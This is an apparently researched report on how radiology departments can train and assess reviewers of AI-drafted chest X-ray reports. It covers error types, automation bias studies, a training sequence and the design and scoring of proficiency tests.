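Whether a reviewer catches an error depends partly on where the evidence is. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) distinguishes errors visible in the text from errors that can be found only by checking the image. To catch some errors, the reviewer also needs the patient's record.

| Error | Example | What exposes it | How hard it is to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
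| Omitted finding | The draft leaves out a small pneumothorax | A search of the whole image; an earlier report, if the finding is old | Very hard |
| Invented finding | The draft reports a lung nodule that isn't there | The image, at the place the draft names | Easy if the place looks normal, hard if something there resembles a nodule |
| Wrong side or site | Fluid is around the right lung, but the draft puts it on the left | The image and its side marker; sometimes the request | Easy for anyone who checks, but easy to skip |
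| Wrong severity or measurement | A 16 mm nodule becomes 6 mm | A fresh look or a repeated measurement | Fairly hard, because the number looks plausible |
| False comparison | "Unchanged since March" | The record, then the earlier images | Easy if no earlier study exists, harder if one does |
| Unsupported recommendation | A repeat CT for a finding that needs none | The confirmed findings, the patient's history and the relevant guideline | Fairly easy for a reader who knows the guideline |

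The last column is a judgement based on how each error works and on the experiments above. No study described here gives a detection rate for each of these errors, and a department's own test results would be better evidence than this judgement.

The frequency of each error is also hard to determine. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study of chest X-rays in which raters identified missed findings in 18.5% of their assessments of AI reports and invented findings in 11.3%. The corresponding figures for radiologists' reports were 17.8% and 9.7%. The review's count for the AI's invented findings doesn't match its percentage, so the 11.3% figure is less certain.

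*RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for report-checking software, shows almost the opposite pattern. Four radiologists logged 1,582 errors in a set of reports, of which 57% were invented findings and only 9% were omissions. But researchers had inserted errors into most of the reports, so these shares largely reflect what they chose to insert and are a poor basis for dividing up training time.

Software can take over some of the proofreading. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted 150 errors into 100 reports, and GPT-4 found them nearly as well as radiologists did. Results on real reports were more mixed. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists checked 50 language-model detections of each type of error. Both confirmed 42 of the transcription errors, but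 only 30 of the left/right errors and 12 of the negation errors, where a missing or misplaced "no" reverses the meaning. A program like this could save the reviewer some typing corrections, but the reviewer would still have to search the image.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, partly because reviewers can miss even a large finding when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83% failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in the last scan, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. A reviewer who checks a draft line by line is similarly looking for the findings it mentions, and may miss others.

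AI drafts may omit many findings. SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company, tested an investigational drafting model that detected 62.6% of lung nodules at first and 80.8% after the company adapted it with its own patients' scans. Even the adapted model would omit nearly one nodule in five. Some omissions are easier to catch, such as a nodule that last year's report describes and the new draft doesn't mention, because a reviewer who reads the earlier report has a reason to look for it.

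When a draft invents a finding, such as a nodule at the base of the left lung, the reviewer at least knows where to look. The error is harder to catch when the image shows something there, such as a nipple shadow or two overlapping blood vessels, that the reviewer can mistake for a nodule after reading the draft. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, and half of the scans had at least one false AI finding. Because each radiologist read each scan both ways, this design can separate the effect of a false mark from the difficulty of the scan. A department could use the same design for AI-drafted reports.

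Many invented findings do little harm. *RadMatch* set out to insert only clinically significant errors, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. The others could send a healthy person for another scan or a biopsy. An error that seems serious to the person who inserted it may seem trivial to the radiologist marking it, so a department should settle such disagreements before it uses the case.

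Reviewers can miss a finding reported on the wrong side because the rest of the sentence is correct. For example, a reviewer reads "small left pleural effusion", sees a small effusion on the right, and moves on. This is an easy mistake because radiologists normally view a chest X-ray as if the patient were facing them, with the patient's right side on the left of the screen. Comparing the findings with the impression exposes the error only if they name different sides. If both name the wrong side, the reviewer has to check the image, although an imaging request that mentions pain on the right should raise suspicion.

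Errors of severity and measurement both involve a real finding. Because a wrong number can look plausible, the reviewer has to repeat the measurement, at least when the result could change treatment or follow-up. A draft can also overstate certainty, for example by reporting a possible fracture as definite. These certainty errors made up 14% of the errors in *RadMatch*, more than omissions did.

A false comparison with an earlier examination takes longer to detect when that examination exists, because the reviewer has to open both sets of images. Even then, a reviewer who checks only the study cited in the draft may miss slow growth, because a nodule can look the same as it did three months ago and still be twice the size it was three years ago.

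An unsupported recommendation often follows from another error, such as advice to follow up a nodule that isn't there. A recommendation can also suit the finding but be wrong for the patient. A draft might advise a CT with contrast dye for someone with a severe allergy to it, or a biopsy of a mass that a surgeon sampled last month. Reviewers can't catch either mistake from the images alone, and a reviewer working quickly through a list of films may not have opened the patient's record.

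### Eight skills an assessor can observe

The classification leads fairly directly to a list of skills. Each one below leaves a trace in the report or in the system's log, so an assessor who has an agreed answer for the case can mark it done or not done. The reviewer:

1. Records the main findings from the images before opening the draft.
2. Adds an important finding that the images show and the draft omits.
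3. Deletes a finding that the images do not show.
4. Corrects a finding that the draft puts on the wrong side or at the wrong site.
5. Replaces a wrong measurement or description of severity with one that the images support.
6. Removes or rewrites a comparison that the patient's earlier examinations do not support.
7. Changes a recommendation that does not fit the confirmed findings and the patient's history.
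8. Keeps a correct finding from the draft, even if it was missing from the reviewer's own first read.

A vaguer list would typically include "understands AI limitations". In the first section's example, the draft report for a 34-year-old man cited an earlier X-ray that did not exist. If a radiologist explained very well that language models can invent comparisons, but signed that report with "No change since the radiograph of 12 March" still in it, one assessor might pass her on "understands AI limitations" because of the explanation, and another might fail her because of the report. Both would have to mark the sixth skill "not done". Her knowledge gives her a reason to check the record, but the patient benefits only if she does check.

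Reviewers need the eighth skill because they can also be too suspicious. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a study at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, in which software read 3,856 CT scans of the brain's blood vessels without showing radiologists the results. It reported 101 aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall, that were absent from the radiologists' reports. Specialists later confirmed 55 and rejected 46, so a reviewer has to go back to the images each time the software reports something she did not see, rather than automatically dismiss or accept it. The software also missed 30 aneurysms that the radiologists found, so the second skill would still matter.

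The same problem arises with full drafts. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports that the extra confirmed findings from the company's models amounted to a 46.5% increase in detection of pneumothorax on chest X-rays. If that is even roughly right, radiologists will sometimes need to correct their own first read rather than the draft. A test made up entirely of wrong drafts would teach them that the error is always in the draft.

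Not every tool requires all eight skills. A priority flag contains no measurement or recommendation to correct, so most of them don't apply. For software that marks nodules, the second, third, fifth and eighth are the main ones needed. A tool that writes only the impression mainly requires the seventh, and a check that the impression matches what the radiologist dictated. A department might add a ninth skill, discarding a draft when the examination falls outside the tool's intended use, such as a child's X-ray when the authorisation covers only adults. But it may be able to set up the AI platform so that such drafts never appear, which would be more reliable than expecting a tired radiologist to remember the rule.

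Departments are most likely to object to the first skill because it takes time. Even a department that doesn't want it in everyday work has a good reason to require it during an assessment, where it can show why a reviewer failed to correct an error. Suppose two radiologists both sign the draft that omits the pneumothorax. One had recorded "small right pneumothorax" in her first read but then accepted the draft, while the other had recorded a normal chest. The first needs practice in going back to the image when the draft differs from her read, and the second needs practice in finding small pneumothoraxes.

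## Designing the training and judging whether it works

A department has to choose how to teach the eight skills. It could lecture reviewers on how AI fails, show them the mistakes its own AI product tends to make, or have them correct a mix of right and wrong drafts and then tell them what they missed. A lecture is by far the cheapest, since one speaker can address the whole department over lunch, but there is little evidence that hearing about AI errors helps people catch them.

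### Two trials of doctors with AI training

Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the course covered what large language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

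Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half of the doctors received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning, including the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps they proposed.

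Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. In the preprint, the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The wrong advice also affected the doctors' first choice of diagnosis, which was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

These averages probably understate the harm, because half of the second group's cases had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points across all six would mean a gap of about 23 points on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot.

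This trial can't show whether AI training works, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trained doctors lost 14 points when given wrong advice. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points from the same advice, the course halved the harm, but if they would also have lost 14, it did nothing to protect them. The trial does show that doctors can complete 20 hours of AI training and still follow wrong advice.

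Comparing trials doesn't settle whether training helps doctors benefit from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' reasoning in one trial, while other work suggests larger benefits when doctors also have AI-literacy training. But those trials used different doctors and cases, so the training may not explain the difference. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial, but all 60 doctors in it had training, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

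*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint that followed up on the Pakistani trial, tested a change to what doctors see on the screen. The 72 participating doctors needed at least 10 hours of AI training, including hands-on practice in evaluating content, according to DecenTrialz's listing of the same title. All of them had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

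One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic-light colour, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of three other language models. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. Because the doctors saw both cues together, we don't know which one helped.

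Neither trial tested radiologists reading images. A written case puts all the facts on the page, but an imaging reviewer has to find the faint white line on the X-ray. The traffic light may be less useful for imaging drafts because it depends on other software detecting the error. Automated checkers of clinical notes were poor at detecting omissions, and a green light beside a draft that omits a pneumothorax could make a reviewer more likely to sign it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, includes an examination for which the AI displayed 99.3% confidence in a wrong diagnosis.

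### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

A search found no study that gave trained and untrained radiologists the same wrong AI output and compared how many errors they caught. In the nearest comparison in medicine, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians read patients' histories along with an AI system's lists of possible diagnoses, and one group did an exercise meant to match their trust to the system's actual accuracy. The two groups were equally accurate. But the exercise gave physicians no feedback on when they were trusting the system too much, and those who did it still overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30%.

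Medical students showed a similar problem with self-knowledge. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, with 65 students improving and 26 getting worse. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their answers without knowing whether the new answers were better. All the students attended the lecture, so the study can't show whether it helped.

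Pathology has no better answer yet. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching the limits of AI early, because young pathologists were the most vulnerable to over-reliance, but it does not test whether this teaching works.

The most useful experiments are older and come from research on industrial automation. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared hearing about software failures with experiencing them. The 24 participants, engineering students in Berlin, ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with software that raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault when something broke. The researchers warned everyone that the software could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half also experienced two faults for which the software gave no alarm, and the experimenter told them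 afterwards how many faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the software worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the software missed another fault later, the warning-only group did almost as well as the others. They had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. In a radiology department, though, a reviewer who learns this way does so from an error in a real patient's report.

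The benefit did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the software raised an alarm but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and her co-authors describe an earlier experiment in which the benefit was limited in the other direction. Students who had experienced false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't look harder for faults when the alarm was silent. A false diagnosis resembles a draft that invents a finding, such as a nodule, while a silent alarm resembles a draft that omits one, such as a pneumothorax. If the same pattern holds in radiology, practice on invented findings won't prepare reviewers to catch omitted ones.

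Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used the same simulation to study how 88 students responded to false diagnoses. Some students received one at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end. The final false diagnosis was followed by 20.4% of the students who hadn't seen the software fail before, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The students' trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking nearly everything. That's encouraging, but the longest sessions lasted only two hours, so the study can't show whether people would keep checking after six months of good drafts.

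Eleven students followed the false diagnosis. Five of them had looked at every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A radiologist could do the same with a chest X-ray, so a log showing that she opened the image and scrolled to the top of the lung doesn't prove that she checked that area. In training, asking her what she saw there is a better test.

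Direct teaching about automation bias can reduce some errors. In an experiment with solo performers and two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people given this training followed fewer wrong instructions from the automation. The training didn't reduce the number of problems they missed when the automation gave no warning, and working in pairs didn't help either. A lecture may therefore help least with omissions, which reviewers find hardest to catch.

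None of this research closely resembles radiology. The Berlin participants were students, the samples were small (18.2% is probably two people out of 11), and a gas reading is much easier to interpret than a chest X-ray. But these experiments changed the training and measured the effect on errors, which none of the studies of doctors did convincingly.

### A training sequence for one drafting tool

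The training sequence below is for a department about to introduce software that drafts full chest X-ray reports. It starts with brief instruction, but most of the time goes to practice. The hours and case numbers are a judgement about what a busy department could manage, as no study has established them.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and local results | Learns what the tool is for, what data it receives and how it did on the hospital's own cases | 1 hour | Professional guidance, no trial |
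| Worked failures | Finds the error in 12 wrong drafts, with the images, in a group | 1 hour | One indirect study |
| Practice with feedback | Corrects 60 drafts alone, 24 of them wrong | 3 hours 40 minutes | Automation experiments and a trial of X-ray reading without AI |
| Supervised live cases | Reports 50 patients from drafts while a colleague reads the same images | Normal reporting time, plus about 2 hours 40 minutes for the colleague | None found |

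**Instructions and local results.** The trainer goes through the manufacturer's instructions for use and the results of local acceptance testing, including the kinds of cases the tool handled badly. An hour should be enough, because instructions and warnings seem to have a limited effect on their own. The Berlin students had clear instructions and a warning, but most of those who had only the warning still overlooked the first fault their system missed.

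In a worked-failures exercise, the group sees an image and a wrong draft, and everyone writes down the error before the trainer reveals it. Twelve drafts allow two examples of each kind of draft error. Ideally, the drafts come from the tool's own failures during local testing. The vendor can supply others, but it might leave out those that reflect worst on the tool.

At the end of training, each reviewer should write a few sentences on where the tool tends to fail. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which people were asked to do something similar. Only half described the AI's weak areas correctly, and they performed significantly better on the task. They may have been the more attentive participants, so writing the description may not have helped them. Even so, a trainer can read 20 short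 answers in a few minutes and see who has misunderstood.

**Practice with feedback.** The reviewer works alone on past examinations for which the department has an agreed answer. She records a first read, opens the draft, corrects it and immediately sees what she got right and wrong. The 24 wrong drafts could include eight omissions, four invented findings and three of each of the other four kinds of error. Omissions get the largest share because they are hard to catch and practice on other errors may not help reviewers find them. If the tool's real failures don't provide enough examples, the trainer can insert errors into correct drafts.

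Feedback should explain why an answer is right or wrong. For a missed pneumothorax, the explanation can be an arrow on the image pointing at the edge of the lung. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports a trial in which 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays without AI, then another 10 as a test. The trial measured how closely the interns' confidence matched their accuracy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Interns without feedback scored 0.05, those who learned only whether they were right scored 0.12, and those who also learned why scored 0.19. Even the best score is low, and it isn't clear whether the interns got better at judging how confident to be or just became more accurate.

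Reviewers also need separate feedback on their recommendations, because marking only their findings can miss mistakes in patient management. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where a resident chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, the resident still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

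The 36 correct drafts are there because too much suspicion is also harmful. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists who were wrong switched to the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer 85.6% of the time. Those doctors did not need training to make them more suspicious of software. The trainer should also tell reviewers that the tool's real error rate is not 24 in 60, or they may misjudge how often to expect a mistake.

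There is little evidence for using 60 cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes two studies that used AI to teach medical students to read X-rays. Students who practised on 100 hip X-rays improved significantly, while those who practised on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. Chest X-rays are also harder to read, so the number of cases may not explain the difference. Sixty drafts take 2 hours 40 minutes at Northwestern's average of 160 seconds per drafted radiograph, and a minute of feedback on each adds an hour. Splitting the work into two sessions would let the trainer choose errors for the second that the reviewer missed in the first.

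In the supervised live stage, the reviewer reviews reports on real patients, and a colleague reads the same images without the draft before each report is signed. Fifty cases are enough to see whether she looks up earlier films, notices an examination outside the software's intended use and knows whom to call when the software stops working. They are too few to measure her detection rate, because if one draft in 50 has a serious error, she will see only about one.

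Both radiologists should write a line in a log whenever one of them disagrees with the draft. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a radiologist's opinion article in AuntMinnieEurope, recommends keeping the log permanently because after a year it would show where the tool fails on that department's own patients. The log would also supply practice cases for the next group of reviewers.

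For 20 radiologists, the whole sequence would take about 166 hours, including the colleagues' time but not the time to prepare the cases. That is close to the 160 hours they would need under the American mammography rule, at eight hours each. A department that can't spare that much time should shorten the instruction and the live cases before it cuts the practice, because the evidence for practice is strongest. Training for software that drafts only an impression from dictated findings would take far less time, perhaps an hour in all.

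A department with 20 reviewers could also test whether its training works before the tool goes live. It could train ten of them, chosen at random, then give all 20 the same new set of drafts, including 24 wrong ones. Each group would have 240 chances to catch an error, which should be enough to reveal a large difference between trained and untrained reviewers, but probably not a small one. The other ten would train after the test, so nobody would sign a patient's report untrained. If a few departments published their results, they would provide the comparison that the literature lacks.

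### Whether redesigning the work would do more

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of automation research, concludes that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If that's right, a department might do better to spend its 166 hours changing the workflow instead.

The review is probably right that training can't eliminate the bias. But Reichenbach and colleagues reduced the share of people who followed a false diagnosis from about one in five to one in 22, and even half that reduction would be worthwhile in a department that signs thousands of drafts. Eliminating the bias is also too high a standard for redesign, judging by the results so far.

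AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in which researchers manipulated some of the AI output and then added saliency maps. Among junior radiologists, the rate of automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, a large improvement from a change to the screen. But about one in five manipulated cases still misled readers overall, and about one in six misled the most experienced. Explanations helped much less in the randomised study of systematically biased AI described in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

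*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence reasonably well. Good explanations, signals of the AI's confidence and feedback on its performance all seemed to help. Either the software or a trainer could provide that feedback, so software design and training sometimes overlap.

Vendors can also change which errors reach the reviewer. In the mammography study, radiologists looked less closely when the AI had missed a cancer. The study suggested that vendors set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, AuntMinnie reports, because readers may be able to dismiss false alarms. It also warned against adding prompts, which slowed readers down. Vendors may find it hard to do both, since software that misses less usually flags more. One accompanying editorial called instead for work on radiologists'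 awareness of the bias.

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research would go further and separate the roles of radiologists and AI. In an editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises, they argue that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". They propose three arrangements, which a hospital could combine:

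- AI goes first and prepares the clinical background from the patient's record, then the radiologist interprets the images.
- The radiologist goes first and interprets the images, then AI writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital divides the cases, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest get both.

Having the radiologist read the images first would keep the draft from influencing her reading. But software that only writes up her findings can't point out a pneumothorax she has missed, and catching missed findings is one of the main reasons to use it. The department could get that benefit back by having the software compare its reading with hers afterwards. She would then have to decide which reading was right, which is a reviewing skill that needs practice.

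Dividing the cases removes automation bias from the examinations that AI handles alone, because nobody reviews them. But if the software clears an X-ray with a small pneumothorax, nobody will correct it. The best model in Lim and colleagues' study missed no more pneumothoraxes than the radiologists did, but the sample was small, and a hospital would need much better evidence before letting software clear chest X-rays unread. Rajpurkar and Topol's editorial is a proposal without results, and they call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patients' outcomes.

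There is still a good case for redesigning the software. Training depends on a reviewer remembering to search the whole image at four in the morning, while software that hides the draft until she has recorded a first read works the same way at any hour. A department that can get this setting from its vendor should probably do so before adding more hours of teaching. Many can't, because they bought a finished product that shows the draft when the case opens.

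People can get around even a better design. A radiologist who knows that a draft is waiting could type "normal" as her first read after a two-second glance. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which examines cases from outside medicine, treats users, technical design and organisations as separate influences on the bias. In *Are the Pilots Onboard?*, Shafique, Chaudhry and Towbin (2023) recommend both teaching radiologists how tools fail and designing systems that discourage over-reliance. A department can use the same practice drafts to measure how much the design helps, hiding the draft at first for half of the cases and showing it from the start for the others. If reviewers catch many more omissions when the draft is hidden at first, the department can show its vendor the difference.

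## Testing reviewers before and after they begin signing

A department can use practice drafts to check whether its training works on average. It also has to determine whether a particular radiologist is ready to sign drafts alone and, months later, whether she still catches errors after a long run of good drafts.

### Readers who already take tests

The American mammography rule doesn't require a performance test, but some other readers of medical images and slides must take one. US federal regulations (eCFR, *Title 42*) require laboratories to test everyone who examines Pap smears, the cell slides used to screen for cervical cancer. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) certifies "B Readers", physicians who classify chest X-rays of workers exposed to dust. In British breast screening, all readers must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, according to *Can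 a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023).

| Test | Cases | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pap smear test (US) | 10 slides in 2 hours | Every year | Pass at 90% |
| B Reader examination (US) | 72 images in 4 hours | Every 5 years | Pass in each of five subjects |
| PERFORMS (UK) | 60 cases | Twice a year | Feedback on performance |

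Breast screening programmes use test sets partly because ordinary audit is slow. According to *Look how far we have come*, high-income countries find roughly 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so it can take years to collect enough cases to judge one reader. Departments that use AI drafts have the same problem if serious errors are rare.

Scores on these sets seem to reflect performance in practice, at least for groups of readers. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the PERFORMS scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening records. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored higher than those who both found few cancers and recalled many healthy women. But a difference between group averages doesn't mean one reader's score reliably predicts her own results.

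None of these tests involves AI drafts. The nearest parallel is the proficiency test for reading Pap smears. Many pathologists normally receive slides on which a cytotechnologist, a laboratory specialist, has already marked the most abnormal areas, and they can see those marks and the cytotechnologist's answers when they take the test. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the test, reports in its *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* that 97% of these pathologists passed in 2025, compared with 84% of the 183 who worked without a cytotechnologist.

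The two groups may differ in other ways. But Crothers, Booth and colleagues (2014) suggest in *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists* that some pathologists may accept the cytotechnologist's answer even when they initially disagree with it. If nearly all the drafts in an AI test were correct, a radiologist could also do well by agreeing with the software, and her score would mostly measure the software's accuracy.

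### Building a test from local cases

For a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, a manageable test might have 50 drafts from the hospital's past examinations, 20 of them wrong and 30 correct. The wrong drafts could include eight omissions, four invented findings and two of each of the other four kinds of error. Reviewers should not have practised on these cases or reported them originally, because they may remember the answers.

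Some of the errors in the test should be ones the tool itself made. But if they come only from a file of mistakes that staff happened to notice, too many will be easy to spot. To find the harder ones, radiologists have to read a batch of images without the drafts, perhaps during local acceptance testing, and then compare their readings with the drafts.

Seeded errors can fill the gaps. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026) includes useful rules for writing them, although the researchers wrote the rules as instructions for software. Each error should be clinically plausible and change the meaning of a sentence, not just its wording. An omitted finding should be important enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, and the report should still read naturally without it. It is easy to break this last rule. If someone deletes "small right pneumothorax"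 from the findings but leaves "repeat film to check re-expansion" in the impression, a reviewer can spot the omission without looking at the image.

Someone other than the person who inserts the seeded errors should check them. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a resident inserted errors into 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists then decided together which errors to keep. A department could copy this procedure but should probably use fewer errors than the study's median of four per report. With one significant error per draft, scoring is simpler and finding an error doesn't lead the reviewer to expect another.

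The supposedly correct drafts need checking too, or the department could penalise a reviewer for fixing a real mistake. Radiologists in the *RadMatch* study logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports without inserted errors, and none of the three was significant. Drafts from a working tool may contain more errors.

One radiologist's opinion isn't enough to establish the right answer. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes three radiologists who reviewed the same AI-generated reports. Of their 369 corrections, only 74 (20%) were supported by more than one reviewer. For the test, at least two radiologists should read each image independently, without seeing the draft, and a third should settle any disagreement. If the patient had a CT scan soon afterwards, it may be a more reliable reference than any of the radiologists' readings.

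Expert agreement doesn't guarantee a fair case either. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (2006), a consortium of professional societies criticised the Pap smear proficiency test for relying on three pathologists to validate each slide. In an educational programme the consortium cited, three experts had agreed on the diagnosis of each slide, but when ordinary participants examined the slides with high-grade lesions, 9% of one type and 17.6% of another proved too unreliable to keep. Crothers and colleagues report that the College of American Pathologists' test uses a slide only if at least 90% of earlier participants, generally a group of 20 or more, gave the agreed answer.

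Few departments can find 20 people to try out their cases, though hospitals with the same tool could share them. The 90% rule also limits the test to errors that nearly everybody catches, because nine in ten pilot readers must catch an error before the department can use it. Departments would do better to show the pilot readers the agreed answer afterwards and ask whether they accept it. A pneumothorax that several colleagues missed but then recognised is a hard case and belongs in the test. If they still can't see it, the department should drop the case.

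The reviewer should take the test under her usual working conditions, with the request and the earlier films available. According to CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, American laboratories must test proficiency-test samples as they do patients' samples, with the same method and the same number of times. So if the software normally shows the draft as soon as a case opens, it should do so in the test. Requiring an independent first read would probably make the errors easier to catch than they are at work. To find out why a reviewer misses errors, the assessor can add a short second part in which she records her own reading of new cases before seeing the drafts.

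A time limit for the whole test lets a reviewer spend longer on a difficult film, as she would on a normal day. At Northwestern's average of 160 seconds per drafted radiograph, 50 drafts would take about 2 hours 15 minutes. The B Reader examination allows slightly more time, at 200 seconds per image. Without a limit, she could search every film for ten minutes, and the department would learn little about how she works when 80 films are waiting.

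A reviewer can probably take the test at her own workstation. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' workplaces and found no significant difference in overall performance.

### Scoring missed errors and harmful changes

The test needs two scores, the detection rate on the 20 wrong drafts and the rate of harmful changes to the 30 correct ones. Changes of style don't count towards either score. The department should decide in advance what counts as a correction. For example, a reviewer who deletes "the lungs are clear" but doesn't add the missed pneumothorax hasn't corrected the draft.

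Either score is easy to game on its own. A radiologist who signs every draft unchanged will make no harmful changes. Another could catch every omitted pneumothorax by adding "small pneumothorax, suggest CT" to every report, but this would lead to many unnecessary scans. Combining the scores into one mark doesn't help much, because the radiologist who changed nothing would still get 30 out of 50. In real work, if only 2.5% of drafts were wrong, 97.5% of her reports would be right.

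The Pap smear test for pathologists punishes missing a high-grade lesion much more than calling a negative slide high-grade, so a pathologist in doubt does better to choose the more serious diagnosis. Each correct answer earns 10 points. A pathologist who gets nine slides right but calls a high-grade lesion negative loses 5 points and fails with 85. If she instead calls a negative slide high-grade, she gets no points for that slide and passes with 90.

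Crothers and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in 420,079 responses to negative slides, from an educational programme before the test began and from the years afterwards. Pathologists' false alarms fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, although the researchers had expected a rise. But on slides with no specific benign condition, false alarms among all participants rose from 1.0% to 1.4%. The scoring may have encouraged some defensive answers, though the effect was small. The consortium wanted both mistakes to score zero.

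A missed pneumothorax is arguably worse than an unnecessary scan. A department can account for this by setting a stricter limit on missed errors than on harmful changes and requiring reviewers to meet both limits.

The two kinds of performance can differ quite a lot. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, linked the test results of 41 Australian readers to their cancer detection rates in the two years before and after the test year. Readers whose detection rate rose had correctly identified a median of 92.5% of the cancer cases in the test but cleared only 66.5% of the cancer-free ones. For readers whose rate fell, the figures were 85% and 83%.

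The first group looks better on detection alone, but the study doesn't report how many healthy women each group recalled in practice. The improving readers also started from a lower detection rate, so part of their improvement may have been due to chance.

Reviewers who make too many harmful changes may need practice on correct drafts. PERFORMS once offered an optional set of cases to help readers recognise features that don't need further tests. Chen and colleagues report that the 317 readers who took the rounds before and after this set had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards, but without a comparison group we can't be sure the set was responsible.

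### What 18 out of 20 can show

Suppose a reviewer corrects 18 of the 20 errors. Her score is 90%, but those 20 are a small sample of the errors she could meet at work. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 70% to 97%, so over the long run she might miss anywhere from about 3% to 30% of errors.

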